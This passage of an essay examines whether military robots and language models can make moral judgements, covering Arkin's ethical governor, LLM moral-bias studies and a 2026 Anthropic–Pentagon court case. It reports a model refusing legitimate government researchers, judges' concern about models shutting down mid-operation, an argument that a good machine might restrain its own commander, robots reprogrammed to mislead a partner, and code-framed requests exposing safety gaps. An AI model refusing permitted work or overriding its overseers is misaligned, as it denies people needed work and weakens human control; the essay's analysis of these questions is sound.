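*Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) summarizes several objections to the governor made by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. One concerns a rule of engagement from Kosovo that allowed soldiers to open fire on someone who was about to endanger life, if there was no other way to prevent it. Applying this rule requires knowing what the person intends and what else might stop them. The governor can check the rule only after something else has answered both questions.

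Other hand-written systems have the same gap. Charisi and colleagues describe a design by Louise Dennis and others in which engineers rank principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and the machine chooses the action that violates them least. But the machine can't recognize harm or property damage on its own, so it relies on outside help to tell it which actions would violate which principles.

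Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, built small robots that try to stop other robots, standing in for people, from entering a danger zone. The rescuer simulates the results of each possible move and picks the best one under its rules. When two robots headed for the danger zone and the rules didn't specify which to save first, the rescuer sometimes switched back and forth between them. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield calls the rescuer an "ethical zombie" because it can't choose how to behave or justify what it did. He still classes it as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale. Sharkey thinks it is closer to Moor's cash machine, because it works in only one situation and its programmers effectively made its choices.

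### Learning from cases

If nobody can write down what experts know, a machine might extract it from their decisions. Susan and Michael Anderson tried this in medicine. When a competent adult refuses a treatment, a health worker can accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. The Andersons' program inferred a general principle from cases in which people had already made the ethically correct choice. Roughly, the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or mean losing a large benefit. The Andersons say nobody had stated this principle before.

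This is an advantage over the governor, since no programmer wrote the principle. But people still had to recognize what mattered in each case. In a later system of the Andersons', as Charisi and colleagues explain, people had already given each case whole-number scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for the patient's choice.

Large language models don't need anyone to score the case, because they can read a description of it. Three studies from 2025 give some idea of how well they judge. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal and colleagues, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This shows that the model can write moral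 advice that people find convincing, which takes some grasp of what matters to them, but not that the advice was right, since fluent writing may also have impressed the readers.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested the stability of models' moral advice. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When doing the most good meant breaking a moral rule, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 participants, most models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was, so they reversed their advice when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers found the biases toward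 inaction and toward "no" again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, and traced them to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Suppose a weapon relies on a model with a bias towards "no", and one of the ten fighters in the village has dropped his rifle to carry a child out of a fire. The model would answer "no" both to "Should we shoot him?" and to "Should we hold our fire?", so whether he lives could depend on which question it is given. A preference for inaction is less alarming in an armed machine, but it could keep the machine from protecting the refugees whom the gunman is shooting at.

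The third study, *From Rogue to Safe AI* by John Mavi, Diana Găitan and Sergio Coronado, tested whether eight leading models would help with acts that plainly violate the laws of war. Most of the models refused, though their explanations varied in clarity and consistency. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations, but requests that used technical language or asked for computer code still exposed weaknesses. An order written as code can be just as illegal, and a weapon would receive many of its orders in that form.

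### Right answers and real reasons

Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may well be more stable, but the studies still show what to test. A verdict that responds to moral reasons, as Semler requires, should change when the relevant facts change and stay the same when only the wording does. Researchers could write three versions of each battlefield scene: the original, one with a single important fact changed, and one that is only reworded. Suppose a model judges the original correctly in 95% of scenes but gets all three versions right in only 70%. In the remaining 25% of scenes, it gave the right answer to the original without reliably following the reasons for it.

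Failing such a test matters even on a generous view of agency. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that a machine can be an agent even if it has no feelings and its programmers can predict everything it does, as long as we can also reasonably explain its behaviour by reasons that it gives. Hooker's example is a household robot that doesn't wash the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says that its joints are rusting and its mechanic has told it to stay away from water. If conversations like this routinely explain what the robot does, its owner can regard it as an agent.

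Language models are very good at conversations like this, but that isn't enough to qualify them as agents, because the reasons they give may not explain their verdicts. If a model gives a thoughtful reason for sparing the man with the child, and an equally thoughtful reason for shooting him when someone rewords the question, its verdict depends on the wording rather than on either reason. People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, so some inconsistency doesn't rule a machine out as an agent. Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a machine cares about anyone, since a good enough rule-follower could be just as consistent.

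### If it could tell, it might refuse

Suppose engineers build a machine that can tell who is morally liable to be killed and kills only those people. An invading army buys one and sends it to attack soldiers defending a neighbouring country. If McMahan is right that none of those soldiers is liable, the machine won't fire on them.

The invaders would not buy a second one, and the defenders might hesitate too. In the middle of an attack, their machine might decide that the militia had coerced the man behind the machine gun, and refuse to shoot him while a patrol was counting on it. If engineers remove its ability to refuse, the machine will do what its owner wants and be only as good as its owner. So armies may reject a truly good machine in favor of an obedient one, which would not be good in any sense that protects its victims from a bad commander.

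An experiment by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield shows how easily an obedient machine can be reprogrammed to act unethically. As Sharkey describes it, one robot played a shell game in which another robot, standing in for a person, had to find the right shell. The first robot could detect when its partner was heading for the wrong shell and would point this out. The researchers then programmed a competitive version, which got to the right shell first and blocked the partner's way, and an "aggressive" version, which sent the partner in the wrong direction. Both versions used the same ability to work out what the other robot was doing. The researchers concluded that it is just as possible to program a robot to be unethical as to be ethical.

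A rifle needs a soldier to fire it, and the soldier can refuse. This weakens the possible defence that rifles can't refuse either and nobody bans them for it. A tyrant who wants to massacre a town has to find enough people willing to do it, and some of them may desert or warn the victims. With enough obedient machines, he needs only a few engineers. This is a good reason to worry about obedient weapons even if they never make a mistake, but it doesn't apply to the case of the gunman firing on refugees.

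Hooker would choose the machine that can refuse. He follows Immanuel Kant in holding that someone who acts for a reason must be able to accept that everyone with the same reason acts the same way. A person who lies for convenience can't accept this, because nobody would believe the lies if everyone did the same. Hooker concludes that unethical behaviour has no coherent reasons behind it and so isn't action, which on his view makes a truly autonomous machine ethical by definition.

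If the machine massacres a village, Hooker can say that by his definition it was merely behaving and not acting, but the villagers will still have been killed. A definition also cannot ensure that a machine always has coherent reasons, which is an engineering problem. Hooker thinks we may not throw an autonomous machine away against its will while it is behaving properly, so commanders could no longer treat it as expendable. He also thinks anyone may use minimal force to prevent unethical behaviour, such as by grabbing a mugger's arm. If that applies to machines, a good one could be justified in restraining its own commander.

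### Machines that may only say no

One possible solution is to let the machine stop an attack that a person has ordered, but never start one. The governor works roughly this way, since it can't fire without a human instruction. Such a machine can't begin a war or choose its own enemies, and it would be useful even if it detected only some of the attacks that are clearly wrong.

How useful this is depends on how often the machine refuses rightful attacks. Suppose officers order 1,000 attacks, 50 of them wrongful, and the machine refuses 80% of the wrongful ones and 2% of the others. It then refuses 40 wrongful attacks and 19 rightful ones. Some of those 19 might have saved a friendly patrol or a column of refugees, so commanders will want to be able to overrule it.

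Arkin gave them that power. According to Communications of the ACM, his design had one override for stopping an attack, like a big red button marked "don't shoot", and another for allowing an attack that the robot had refused. Before using the second, the operator would hear the robot's objection, and then two people would have to sign off. A message would also go to military lawyers, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Matthias concluded that the governor is an ethical *adviser*. That seems right, but an adviser can still do some good if people have to sign off on ignoring it. If officers overruled half of its refusals at random, it would still prevent 20 of the 50 wrongful attacks.

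The greater danger is that somebody quietly disables the governor. Each prohibition had a setting that marked it as active or inactive, and the software ignored the inactive ones. The designers wanted any change to the rules drawn from the laws of war to require two-key permission. This protects against a reckless lieutenant but not against a government that holds both keys, because a restraint that the owner can remove protects people mainly from the owner's mistakes. Charisi and colleagues likewise warn that people can deliberately build machines to behave unethically, or induce well-designed ones to do so.

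A second way out is for the law to set the machine's limits, rather than its own conscience or its owner's. Formosa and Ryan, who defend moral machines in *Making Moral Machines*, count the laws of war among the areas where people broadly agree, which should make them easier to build in than most of morality. But the invaders' machine could follow all of those laws and still kill only defenders. Someone also has to verify that the version in the field is the one that lawyers approved, and a state at war has strong reasons to keep inspectors away.

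The remaining option is to give such machines no lethal role. Wood's robots, which disable people instead of killing them, would be one version, and Arkin's robot for Parkinson's patients is a more complete one. Sharkey favours this approach generally. She sees some value in trying to build robots that behave ethically, but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. The drawback is that some people whom a lethal machine would have saved would die, such as the three villagers who die if the commander sends a patrol instead.

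### Safe machines or moral ones

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins would give up the attempt to build moral machines. In a 2019 paper, to which Formosa and Ryan reply at length, they argue that none of the usual reasons for building them is good enough. In their view, robots don't need morality just because they will work where they can hurt someone. A toaster can hurt someone, and nobody thinks it needs to reason about ethics. An automatic lift door needs a sensor that stops it from closing on people. They think engineers should make machines safe and restrict where they work. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, makes unpredictable moves, but this does no harm because it can only play Go.

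Formosa and Ryan agree about the toaster but not about every machine. They think safety isn't enough when a machine could cause harm by doing nothing, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. If there is also no time to ask a person, or some other reason not to ask, the machine needs to make a moral judgement. Their main example is a self-driving car that can't avoid hitting somebody. Robbins has suggested keeping such cars in special zones without pedestrians or human drivers, but Formosa and Ryan reply that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous.

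Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider a car that won't start if its driver has been drinking, and ask what happens to a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner. They argue from this case that we often don't know which uses of a machine are immoral, and so shouldn't build that judgement into it. Formosa and Ryan answer that a car with a simple lock is worse than one that can make moral judgements, because it can't even consider her reasons. Likewise, a weapon with a simple lock that prevents it from firing near a school can't consider the reasons for firing at a gunman who is inside shooting the pupils.

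For weapons, though, van Wynsberghe and Robbins seem to have the stronger argument, because an army can choose where to send its machines, while a car has to drive where people live. Burri's warship hunter operates in a restricted setting, an empty sea, and is useful there without making moral judgements. Formosa and Ryan themselves say that we may want to keep people involved when machines are designed to kill, and that the worries about military robots are reasons to ban them or to think very carefully before using them. They treat these as reasons against certain uses, not against moral machines in general.

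They also answer the objection that owning a moral machine would be wrong in the way that owning a slave is. They argue that a machine that handles moral questions in one narrow area has no important moral status, so people may use it as they like. If so, a weapon whose only moral ability is to decline illegal attacks would not raise the problem that Zárdai sees in building conscious robots for war.

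But moral abilities may make a weapon harder to rely on, a point Formosa and Ryan take from Heather Roff and David Danks. A simple bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, whereas a weapon with built-in ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. People who live near the target would want that restraint, but the commander has to plan for the possibility that the weapon won't explode.

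### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, went to court over a version of this problem. Anthropic makes the Claude language models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its usage policy for military customers always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account of events, which is largely undisputed.

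A Department of War (2026) strategy memo of 9 January on "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, as Defense One (2026) reported. It also rejects models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had other suppliers, who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. The department also said publicly that it did not intend to remove humans from decisions about targets, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Fortune noted that the dispute might depend on what each side meant by "autonomous".

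Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them, and that without proper oversight the weapons can't exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. In Heyns's terms, his objection mostly concerns "can they do it?" rather than "should they do it?". He did not say that machines must never decide who dies, so better technology might remove the objection.

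The department held that the law and the government, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. It did not argue that machines should kill freely. A good argument for its position is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive, and a company's moral judgement may be no better than a general's. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he claimed the right not to supply a product for a use he considered unsafe, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. If the same is true of the law on weapons, "any lawful use" may permit a great deal, since governments have only just agreed to start developing international rules.

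On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it said the department was free to choose another supplier. It also found that the ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

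The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, under a different law. Two of the three judges held that the department could reasonably exclude Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and said what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why". The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* (2026) reports that they took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. The third judge thought the law required a malicious motive.

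The evidence for such a shutdown included a case where Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This was apparently the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the district court also discussed. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that a military model would fail in battle, but it shows that trained restraints can block legitimate work.

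The two courts were partly looking at different kinds of limit. A clause in a contract leaves the machine as obedient as before and relies on the customer to keep a promise. A refusal that the company has trained into the model doesn't depend on that promise, but the model may refuse at the wrong moment, and soldiers could die as a result. The judges worried about a model stopping in the middle of an operation, which is the commander's objection to a machine that can refuse, but they didn't have to decide whether some operations ought to stop.

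Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.
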